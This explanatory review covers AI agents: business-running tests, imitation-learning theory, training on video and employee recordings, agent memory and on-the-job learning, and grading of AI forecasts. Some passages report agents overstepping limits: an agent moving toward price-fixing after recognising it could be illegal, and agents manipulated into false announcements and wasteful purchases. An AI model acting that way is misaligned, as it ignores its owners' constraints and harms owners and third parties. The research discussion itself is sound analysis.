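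The newest models have had a similar but very short test. On 30 November, Andon Labs gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon five online businesses each to start and run for 77 hours, with $1,000 per business and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. An agent that spent nothing would probably have done better. Few people could make a new business profitable in three days either, so the test is weak evidence of how the businesses would have done after a year.

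### Whether a good test result justifies trust

An agent that does well in a test may still be the wrong choice for its owner, who may want something the test doesn't measure. In E-Commerce Bench, GPT-5.5 ranks above Claude Opus 4.8 by average profit (702,000 yuan to 498,000), but it went bankrupt in two of its five runs, while Claude Opus 4.8 never did. An investor with a hundred such shops might reasonably prefer GPT-5.5, but someone who had put their life savings into one shop should choose Claude Opus 4.8.

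Owners could tell the agent how much risk to take and what it must not do. MiniCorp suggests that such guidance can change an agent's strategy. But the guidance doesn't always restrain the agent. TechRepublic reports that Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could break US competition law, and later moved towards similar arrangements anyway. Owners also can't list every preference in advance, so the agent would have to infer some from what they have done before.

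Other people can also manipulate an agent, especially once they know it makes the decisions. Anthropic's employees talked Claudius into discounts and free goods. In the second phase, one of them convinced it, without any evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and Claudius then announced that a member of staff had won the job. According to Futurism, when Wall Street Journal reporters tested a similar shop with a starting balance of $1,000, the agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

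Some models are now fairly hard to cheat. In E-Commerce Bench, 0.12% of Claude Opus 4.7's spending on orders went to fraudulent suppliers, compared with 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, those suppliers used the same five scams in every run, whereas real fraudsters look for whatever works. A trick that works on one copy of a model may also work on thousands of others, while a con artist has to deceive human shopkeepers one at a time. Low fraud losses in a fixed test are therefore weaker evidence that an agent is hard to cheat than they would be for a person.

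The last objection is that an agent can't take responsibility for a loss, because it has no money to repay it with and no career to damage. The usual answer is to let the agent recommend and a person decide. Luna, an agent that manages a shop for Andon Labs in San Francisco, recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. People reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). The review was needed because Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

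Human review works for a rare and serious decision like a dismissal, but reviewing every order for bread would take up most of the time the agent saves. For small decisions, an owner can instead limit how much the agent could lose. Businesses already do this with employees, who usually couldn't repay a large loss either, by giving them a budget and requiring approval above a certain amount. Anthropic went further with Claudius, which couldn't pay for anything itself even in the second phase and had to go through a person for every purchase.

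## What agents learn from human actions

Saying that agents learn from human actions can mean three things. Developers train models on records of what people did, such as a recording of someone filling in a spreadsheet. A personal assistant may adapt to its user by watching, for example by noticing that they never accept meetings before ten. An agent may also get better at a job by doing it, as a new employee does. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, a model trained on a million hours of recorded spreadsheet work may still forget what its user told it the day before.

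### Copying people, and how small errors grow

Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict what a person did in each situation. To build an agent that reschedules dentist appointments, a developer could collect records of receptionists at work, pairing what was on the screen at each moment with what the receptionist did next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the objective as

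π̂ = arg min E[ℓ(*s*, π)], with *s* drawn from *d*(π\*)

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and π\* is the expert's policy. The situations *s* come from *d*(π\*), the mix that the expert encounters. The penalty for choosing differently from the expert is ℓ. The goal of training is to find the policy with the lowest average penalty.

The agent learns only from situations that arose in the expert's work, but once it works alone, its own actions determine what it sees next. If a receptionist never opens the wrong patient's file, there is no record of how to recover from that mistake, so an agent that makes it has nothing to copy.

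Ross and Bagnell proved how much harm this can do. Suppose the agent departs from the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, and each of the task's *T* steps carries a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (wrong). The agent's expected total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as *T*²ε. One factor of *T* arises because a longer task has more steps where the agent can make a mistake, and the other because each mistake can spoil all the steps after it.

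With ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100, the limit is 100, the highest possible total cost over 100 steps. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out complete failure, even for an agent that copies the expert correctly 99% of the time. The expected cost is usually lower and depends on what happens after a mistake.

| Effect of a slip | Expected cost over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| No effect on later steps | 1 |
| Each output depends on the previous one (an example that Ross and colleagues cite) | 29 |
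| The agent never recovers | 37 |
| Theoretical limit, *T*²ε | 100 |

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The agent trains on the expert's records and then attempts the task. The expert reviews the situations the agent got into and notes what they would have done in each. The developer adds these corrections to the records, retrains the agent and repeats the process. The agent now has examples of how to leave the wrong patient's file.

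The extra cost is then at most about *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately. If a wrong action wastes one step, the limit in the example falls from 100 to 1. If it takes five steps to repair, the limit is 5. However, ε in DAgger is the error rate in the situations that the agent itself reaches, rather than those the expert reaches. The agent's situations are likely to be messier, so an error rate of 1% may be harder to achieve.

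DAgger doesn't help if mistakes are permanent, because *u* can then be as large as *T*. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, no method that consults the expert can improve on behaviour cloning. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) reviews a later proof that DAgger can do better when the expert could recover from the agent's mistakes. In most computer work, an expert could do so until someone presses "send" or "pay". A wrong date in a form is easy to correct, but if an agent gives up the only free appointment before Christmas, it can't get it back.

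These results are about agents that learn only by imitation. Current agents start from language models trained on a great deal of text about software, so they can often recover from problems that no demonstration covered. But the theorem still gives developers a reason to want records of mistakes and repairs as well as flawless demonstrations.

### Turning video into training data

People have uploaded millions of screen recordings that show how to use software. A video shows what appeared on the screen but not what the person pressed or clicked, and behaviour cloning needs both. Developers therefore train another model to infer the actions, which is often easy. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* points out that if a "K" appears on the screen, the person probably pressed the K key.

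For *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to play Minecraft while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers each action from the video frames before and after it. Because the later frames show the action's result, the model doesn't have to predict the player's intentions, and it needed about a hundredth of the data that behaviour cloning would have needed to predict the actions equally well. It identified 90.6% of key presses correctly in recordings that weren't used to train it.

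Baker and colleagues then used the model to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web with the players' actions, and trained a second model to predict those actions from the earlier frames alone. The resulting agent could chop down trees, swim and hunt, but it averaged 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the contractors averaged 5.44.

In *VideoAgentTrek*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to ordinary computer use. They collected tutorials from YouTube and kept the parts with a visible cursor, which were likely to show someone working and not just talking. One model marked when each click, scroll or burst of typing began and ended. Another identified where the person had clicked or what they had typed, and GPT-5 added a short reason for each step. The 39,000 videos produced 1.52 million steps.

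Xiong, Gu and colleagues (2026) used about a hundred times as many videos in *Video2GUI*. Starting from the titles and descriptions of 500 million YouTube videos, they selected 4.16 million tutorials, which last about 300,000 hours in total. Gemini 3 Pro extracted 12.7 million sequences of actions from the videos, covering more than 1,500 applications and websites. By comparison, *CUA-Suite* (2026) reports that the largest open collection of expert recordings made for this purpose has about 55 hours.

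The table shows how much training on video tutorials helped small models complete whole tasks. Each model is compared with a similar one that had human demonstrations but no training on tutorials.

| System | Material from video | Test | Without video | With video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoAgentTrek | 1.52 million steps | OSWorld-Verified (desktop) | 9.3% | 15.8% |
| Video2GUI | 12.7 million sequences | OSWorld (desktop) | 10.4% | 12.3% |
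| Video2GUI | 12.7 million sequences | AndroidWorld (phone) | 23.3% | 31.9% |

VideoAgentTrek's gain may be smaller than it looks, because its 15.8% seems to include a benefit from extra computation during the test. Even taken at face value, these are modest returns on so much video, and a hundred times more of it didn't produce a larger gain on desktop tasks. (The two projects used different models, so they aren't strictly comparable.)

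Video seems to be better at teaching a model where things are on the screen. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can find the right button or icon in a crowded professional program. Xiong and colleagues' model scored 41.2% before any of this training, 49.3% after training on human demonstrations alone, and 56.9% after training on both demonstrations and video. But when trained on video alone, the model completed 6.0% of the AndroidWorld tasks, down from 16.4% with no extra training. Xiong and colleagues think a model needs cleaner examples to learn to follow complex instructions.

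A model can also learn the wrong cues from tutorial videos. Tutorial makers often mark the button they are about to click with a red box or an arrow, so a model may learn to look for these marks, which real programs don't have. Even without them, a recording reveals the answer if the cursor is already on the button. In *T2T Technical Report*, Xie, Fei and colleagues (2026) discarded videos with many such markings and searched backwards in the others for a frame in which the cursor was still elsewhere. They used GPT-5.5 to infer the actions and obtained over a million training examples from about 17,000 videos. An 8-billion-parameter model improved on four benchmarks after training on some of these examples, but the benchmarks test single steps or finding things on the screen, so it isn't clear that the model would finish more tasks.

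An agent can also watch a tutorial when it needs one. *Watch and Learn* (2025) reports that existing models scored up to 3 percentage points higher on OSWorld when they were given examples extracted from videos during the task. In *Video-as-Experience*, Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built an agent that first tries the task without help, then watches a recording of its attempt and scores itself. If the score is too low, it writes a guide based on a relevant YouTube tutorial, including what the presenter says, and tries again, up to three attempts in total.

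The agent completed 50.0% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks, compared with 41.2% for the model it was based on. Part of the improvement came from letting the agent make three attempts and score itself. A version that did this without tutorials completed 45.7%. The tutorials and the training in how to use them therefore account for roughly half of the improvement. They helped most with office software and apparently did not help with operating system tasks, where the score fell from 62.5% to 50.0%.

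Standard Intelligence has worked at the largest scale. It trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of contractors' recordings, used it to label the actions in 11 million hours of screen video, and trained an agent called FDM-1 on part of the result. In the company's internal tests, the inferred labels worked better than the contractors' recordings for moving the mouse but worse for typing. The company has published demonstrations, such as modelling a gear in a design program, but no scores on public benchmarks, so FDM-1 can't be compared with the other agents.

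### Recording employees at work

Tutorials are also limited as training data because presenters tend to rehearse and edit out their mistakes. Recordings of ordinary work would include mistakes and recoveries, which would give an imitating agent the examples it lacks. Companies can get such recordings from their own staff.

In April 2026, Fortune, citing Reuters, reported that Meta was installing software on its US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots for training AI (Roytburg, 2026). Meta argued that its models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Meta promised not to use the data in performance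 reviews and said it had safeguards for sensitive content.

Many employees objected. Citing a BBC report, Toohey's *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (2026) says that more than 1,500 people signed a petition and that by early June Meta was letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Later that month, Meta paused the programme because sensitive data had become visible throughout the company, according to Washenko's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026). Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) still described it as suspended in mid-September.

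The leak shows that a company's promise about how it will use recordings doesn't protect anyone if the company can't control who sees them. Meta has not shown publicly that the recordings improved its models, so it is impossible to weigh any benefit against the damage.

### Demonstrations compared with practice

Reinforcement learning avoids some of the problems of imitation. The agent learns from its own mistakes without an expert commenting on every step, and it can become better than the people it might have copied. But it learns nothing until it succeeds at something, which may never happen by chance.

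In Minecraft, human demonstrations got an agent to the point where reinforcement learning could help. To collect a single log, a player already facing a tree has to hold down the attack button for 60 consecutive steps. An agent that pressed it at random half the time would do this about once in a billion billion attempts. Baker and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from scratch got almost nowhere, and that imitation alone produced a slow player. When they applied reinforcement learning to the agent that had learned from video, it made diamond tools, which takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions.

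Office work is harder for agents to practise than Minecraft because somebody has to create the tasks and a way of scoring them. *WorkGenesis* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates this for 65 occupations. The system finds real documents on the web, such as a template or a data file, and writes a plausible request, supporting files and a marking scheme around them. An agent then attempts the task. If the agent loses marks, the system works out whether the agent, the task or the marking scheme was at fault, and repairs the task or marking scheme if needed. It discards a task that still has the same fault after three rounds.

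Zhu and colleagues made 20,000 tasks this way and trained a 35-billion-parameter model on them, without using any recordings of people at work. The model's success rate rose from 13.4% to 25.2% on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of long tasks written by bankers, consultants and lawyers.

However, the model learned by imitating another model, GLM-5.2, as it worked through the tasks, rather than by reinforcement learning, and Zhu and colleagues didn't train a comparable model on human recordings. The result therefore doesn't show that practice works better than demonstrations for office work, but it does show that the demonstrations can come from a model. Human expertise still enters through the documents and through whatever GLM-5.2 learned in its own training, but the method didn't require watching people work.

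A developer who can score a task automatically probably needs only enough recordings of people doing it to get the agent started. Recordings should remain more useful when success is hard to score, as with writing a tactful email, or when the agent is meant to do the job as one particular person would.

### Assistants that adapt to one person

Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, described assistants that watch their users in *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994). One of them, Maxims, handled email. Whenever the user deleted, forwarded or filed a message, Maxims stored the action with features of the message, such as the sender. When a new message arrived, it found the most similar past cases and predicted what the user would do. It assigned the prediction a higher confidence if those cases closely matched the new message and the user had treated them all the same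 way.

The user set two thresholds for this confidence. Above the "do-it" threshold, Maxims acted by itself. Between the lower "tell-me" threshold and the "do-it" threshold, it made a suggestion and waited. For example, with a "tell-me" threshold of 60% and a "do-it" threshold of 90%, Maxims would suggest archiving a newsletter if it was 80% confident that the newsletter belonged in the archive. Users could give the agent more freedom as they came to trust it. A new agent started slowly because it had no cases to compare, so Maes let it query other users' agents.

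Modern assistants mostly store what they learn in memory files, text that the harness keeps between sessions and adds to the context when it seems relevant. A user can write "never book me before ten" once instead of declining twenty early meetings for the assistant to learn from. But this is learning from what the user says more than from what the user does. Maes's thresholds would also be harder to apply to a language model because its stated confidence is unreliable.

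Two lines of research are closer to what Maes had in mind. One uses the corrections people make anyway. If an assistant drafts an email and the user deletes the jokes before sending it, the deletion is evidence of what the user wants. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), Gao and colleagues had a language model describe the preference behind each edit and apply it to similar drafts later. This reduced editing in tests on summaries and emails. However, GPT-4 simulated the users, and real people are less consistent about what they change.

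The other approach is to watch everything the user does on a computer. Shaikh and colleagues, in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025), built a system that turns screenshots into statements about the user, each with a level of confidence. For example, it might conclude from messages to a friend that the user is preparing for a wedding. An assistant can then offer help the user hasn't requested. Shaikh and colleagues found the statements accurate and well calibrated in a small evaluation. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that an assistant saves its user time over several months.

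### How much stored experience helps

*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of memory more directly. It has 26 scenarios, each a series of sessions. In an early session, the agent encounters something worth keeping, such as a preference, a procedure or a correction. The harness then clears the context, and a later session tests whether the agent uses what it learned without being reminded. In some scenarios, the information is in memory from the start and the agent only has to look it up. Xue and colleagues ran the later sessions with and without access to the stored material and compared the results to measure what the memory contributed.

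All seven models tested in the Hermes harness did better with memory. The overall gain was between 0.13 and 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it depended greatly on what the agent had to remember.

| What the agent had to use | Average gain | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and preferences | 0.30 | 0.23–0.37 |
| Corrections to earlier information | 0.26 | 0.12–0.36 |
| Procedures with several steps | 0.10 | 0.03–0.19 |
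| Information already in memory | 0.08 | 0.05–0.11 |

An assistant with memory is thus much better at remembering that its user dislikes early meetings, but only slightly better at repeating a complicated procedure. The small gain in the last row suggests that storage isn't the main problem. Xue and colleagues found in the agents' records that the agents often planned before checking what they had saved, or kept an outdated note next to the current one.

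Memory can also make an agent perform worse. Xue and colleagues ran one model, MiniMax-M2.7, in several harnesses. In the Agent-Zero harness, it scored 0.08 lower overall with stored experience than without it, and 0.27 lower on facts and preferences. Their own improved harness, Hermes+, raised the overall gain from 0.13 to 0.15, but this increase is smaller than the variation between runs.

PAST-Bench is good evidence that notes can help an assistant serve its user, because the two conditions differ only in the stored material. It is weaker evidence that assistants learn by watching, because the scenarios are artificial and mainly test whether an agent keeps and finds information. They involve little inference of preferences from behaviour. The models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are also at least a generation old.

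The privacy risk rises with the amount an assistant observes. Maxims had access to one person's email. A system that takes screenshots captures bank balances, medical letters and messages from friends who never agreed to be recorded, and someone who gains access to its conclusions gets a summary of the user's life without having to read the originals. Storing everything on the user's own computer would reduce the risk of a leak like Meta's, but the friends' messages would still be recorded without their consent, and some risk of a leak would remain if the assistant sent parts of its memory to a model running elsewhere.

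PAST-Bench's agents gained a lot from plain facts and corrections, so most users could probably get much of the benefit by giving an assistant a file of their preferences that they can read and edit. Nobody seems to have measured how much constant observation would add.

### Why notes differ from changed weights

A model's abilities come from its weights, which in most products stay fixed after release. An agent that keeps notes therefore starts each session with the same model, and what it has "learned" is text that it has to read again.

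This limits what an agent can learn. The notes have to fit into the context window along with the task, so a long history has to be shortened or left out. The agent also has to look at the right note at the right moment, which the agents in PAST-Bench often failed to do. And some skills are difficult to write down, such as typing fast, which people don't learn just by reading where the keys are.

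A longer context window solves only part of this problem. The agent can keep complete records instead of summaries, but it still has to interpret them from scratch each time, which takes computation.

Changing the weights would make a lesson part of how the model responds, so the agent wouldn't need to look it up. But training on new material can damage older abilities, and a user can't find and delete a lesson in the weights the way they can delete a line from a file. A company would also need either a separate version of the model for each customer or some way to stop one customer's secrets from reaching another. Researchers have tried updating weights during use. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) mentions one such method, TT-SI, in which an agent generates extra training examples from cases it is unsure about and trains on them. But the paper excludes such methods from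 its own tests, and PAST-Bench also involves no retraining.

Developers release new models and may train them on what earlier ones did, which improves the product for everyone after some months. But these improvements arrive late and may have nothing to do with a particular employer's office, so they don't give that employer an assistant that learns the job. Xu and colleagues treat doing the work and improving at it as two connected loops, and they list improving an agent without disrupting its current responsibilities as an unsolved problem.

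If learning on the job means lasting improvement from experience, by any method, then an agent whose notes help it work better next month has learned. The practical question is how much notes can improve an agent's work.

### Whether agents get better with experience

Learn2Play Bench provides the best evidence that agents learn. Li and colleagues wrote 20 text games with hidden rules that no model could have known from its training. In one, working hard does nothing for the player's career, but stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. An agent plays each game five or ten times and can keep records between attempts. In half of the games, the characters or the layout change each time while the rules stay the same, so repeating a winning sequence of moves isn't enough.

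The scores for all the games use the same scale. The last column compares the final two or three attempts with the first two or three.

| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Best human player | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
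| Five best human players | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |

The improvement came from experience. Kimi K3 improved by 16.9 points when it could read all the records of earlier attempts, but by 0.3 when Li and colleagues erased them. Claude Opus 5 went from improving by 11.4 points to declining by 5.1.

The best human player scored higher than any agent, but the top five people averaged less than Claude Opus 5.5. Li and colleagues emphasise the best people's higher scores, but they chose the top players by their best attempts, which favours people on that measure. The leading agents improved about as much as the best player. People tried more varied strategies and recovered from setbacks more often, whereas agents tended to settle for a strategy that partly worked.

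How an agent stores its experience also matters. For Kimi K3, complete records worked better than any method that condensed them into lessons. For Claude Opus 5, some of the methods that wrote lessons did slightly better than complete records, so summaries are not always a mistake. But a hasty lesson can be worse than none. In a game about making gems, one agent saw a single combination of ingredients fail and wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked.

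The strongest evidence against such learning comes from the simulated shops in E-Commerce Bench. Although the agents could save notes, most of them got worse deals from familiar suppliers as the year went on and made a larger share of their deals with fraudulent suppliers.

The two results are less contradictory than they look. A Learn2Play game ends with a score, and the agent can then start again and try something different. The whole history is short enough to keep for several attempts. A shop runs only once, the consequences of a decision may appear weeks later, and the relevant records get lost among thousands of others. The agents in E-Commerce Bench also hardly used their notes. Some of the difference may also come from the models, since Learn2Play includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which are newer than any model tested in the shops.

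Most jobs are more like the shop. Even in Learn2Play, the agents learned more slowly when the surroundings changed, and they couldn't always use the rules they knew. In a game about a haunted inn, one agent worked out which rooms were safe for which guests, but filled them without thinking ahead and had no safe room left for a later guest.

Current agents can therefore learn on the job in a limited sense. They remember facts and corrections well and can discover simple rules when they get quick feedback and repeated attempts. There is little evidence that they build up the kind of skill that makes an employee more valuable after a year, and some forecasters expect this gap to delay capable agents. A convincing test would give two identical current agents the same real job for several months, erase one agent's notes every evening, and compare their work at the end.

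## How earlier forecasts of agents turned out

The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a forecast that within a year, some agent will learn enough from a month of working for customers to fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks, without any change to its model. The forecast can be checked because it has a deadline and a measurable outcome. But it has no probability, so if it fails, it will be hard to judge how wrong it was. A failure would be a much bigger error for someone who had given it a 90% chance than for someone who had given it 20%.

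Probabilities also make a track record easier to judge, because about four in five of the events a forecaster rates at 80% should happen. The State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its yearly forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. How good that 48% hit rate is depends on how likely the predicted events seemed at the time.

Whether a forecast counts as correct also depends on the grader's judgement. One of the report's 2024 forecasts was that an app made by someone who can't code would go viral. The report counts this as correct, citing Formula Bot, which was built on Bubble, a tool for making apps without code. Formula Bot fits the forecast's wording but is weak evidence that agents can write software. Other forecasts are too vague to grade as written. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to make Anthropic's prediction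 more precise before it could be proven true or false.

### Agents that would join the workforce in 2025

In January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". He gave a date but no way to measure the change, and "might" is compatible with any outcome. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, made a more specific forecast that ChatGPT would start doing things in the real world in 2025, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

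Cal Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, argues that none of the predicted changes happened. Agents for work other than programming never matched the programming agents Claude Code and Codex. ChatGPT Agent once spent 14 minutes trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

Newport is right about errands. In early 2026, the best agent on ClawBench completed only a third of its tasks on live websites. But he treats programming agents as a success from previous years that the industry hoped to repeat elsewhere. Anthropic first released Claude Code in February 2025, after Altman's statement. By September it was generating revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, so the first half of Altman's forecast came true for programmers.

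The second half of Altman's forecast is harder to grade because he didn't say how large a "material" change would be. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms actively use AI. But a firm can use AI without producing more. METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025, which is a reason to doubt that agents had much effect on output that year.

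OpenAI's next forecast was similar. Axios' *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year* (2026) quotes Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, as saying that within a year proactive assistants would run constantly in the background and people would be able to trust them to make decisions and act for them. With less than a month left, the first part has largely come true, since assistants built on OpenClaw can already check a user's accounts without being asked. The second part has not come true, since in ShellBench's November results the best model passed 62.5% of tasks, and 15.7% of all attempts broke at least one safety criterion.

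### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop from mid-2025 onwards. It is a single story and does not give a probability for each event. They considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

AI 2027 predicted that in mid-2025 companies would advertise agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito or add up a month's expenses. These agents would ask before buying anything, bungle tasks in amusing ways and struggle to attract users. Specialised coding agents would begin to transform programming, sometimes saving hours or days of work.

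The AI Futures Project graded this part of its own AI 2027 scenario as correct in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, and few people used it. Some of this was easy to foresee, because OpenAI had released Operator, an earlier computer-using agent, before the scenario came out. The prediction that coding agents would do well while personal assistants stayed unpopular was more impressive.

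For numerical predictions, the group calculated a pace of progress, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April. The scenario had it reaching $500 billion in June, but it got there in October, so two months of predicted growth took about six, a pace of roughly a third.

Progress across all categories ran at 58–66% of the predicted pace. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the group prefers the lower estimate. At 65% of the predicted pace, an event that the scenario places one year after publication would happen about 18 months after it.

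The results for individual measures varied widely:

- **SWE-bench Verified:** The group predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
- **Time horizons:** METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on the graph they had published, which contained an error.
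- **Uplift:** The effect of AI on the speed of AI software research was well behind the prediction.

Uplift scored low partly because the AI Futures Project later lowered its estimate of the starting point. The group explained that it wrote the scenario before METR's productivity trial came out, so its estimate for early 2025 was too high. By late 2025, it thought uplift had reached about the level it had originally assumed for the start of the year. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a member of the group said this revision was the main reason uplift scored only 17%. Uplift may therefore have grown considerably during 2025 despite the low score.

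*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, was more favorable than the forecasters' own assessment, even though forecasters have an interest in grading themselves well. It found that events were about one month behind the scenario, with those predicted by August 2025 essentially complete by the end of September. Counting from the scenario's publication in April, that is five months of predicted progress in six months, or about 83% of the predicted pace.

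### How the scenario fared in 2026

The scenario's first chapter for 2026, "Coding Automation", describes a leading agent that solves well-specified coding problems very quickly but fails at simple long tasks. It compares the agent to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project called this chapter "very on-point".

The next chapter, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives them priority in computing power, but the group saw no sign of this. The chapter predicted a six-month gap between the leading Chinese and American models, close to the actual gap of about seven months. The update came too early to grade the chapter on late 2026, which predicts turmoil in the job market for junior programmers.

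The August update put the overall pace at 70–90%, up from 58–66%. Part of that increase may be because the group dropped older predictions from the calculation, including mid-2025 benchmark forecasts that had turned out too high.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution amounted to a 1.7-fold acceleration, which put this measure five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such an acceleration had been less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

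A forecast that gave an event less than a 4% chance is seriously wrong if the event happens, but METR's estimate is uncertain. METR would not be surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, so the true lead over the scenario could be much smaller or larger than five months. The estimate also covers only one company's research, so it doesn't show that personal assistants or business agents have caught up with the scenario.

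### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

In late 2024 and early 2025, AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They were therefore much more optimistic about AI's abilities than the general public.

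The table shows the median forecasts. Where there are two starting figures, the second includes o3, a model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported bugs) | 55.0%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
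| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall. The largest error was on Cybench, partly because some people thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking skills. Many expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to approach 90% because developers put so much effort into that benchmark. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later.

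The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. The three companies' revenue was closer to $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many forecasters also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it actually grew 4.8-fold.

The survey's respondents also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 65% for autonomy, 60% for cybersecurity and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score averages the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. For these forecasts it is (0.35² + 0.4² + 0.7²) / 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' skill.

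Even someone who correctly forecast the 2025 OSWorld score could have greatly overestimated how useful an assistant would be. Agents improved faster on the benchmark than the median forecaster expected, but its tasks are simple ones, like adding page numbers to a document. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 20.6% of the longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

AI Digest ran another survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. It covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and uplift, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The forecasts can't be fully graded until the year ends.

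### Forecasts for 2026 that soon looked too low

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts for the year in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon by the end of December was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The best published horizon at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Continuing the trend since 2019 would have given a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, but she set her median higher because growth seemed to have accelerated.

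METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Going from 4 hours 49 minutes to 24 hours takes 2.3 doublings, and this model accounted for 1.3 of them. Cotra distrusted the exact figure, but the results on individual tasks also suggested a long horizon. Of the 19 software tasks in the suite that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least once and four reliably. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

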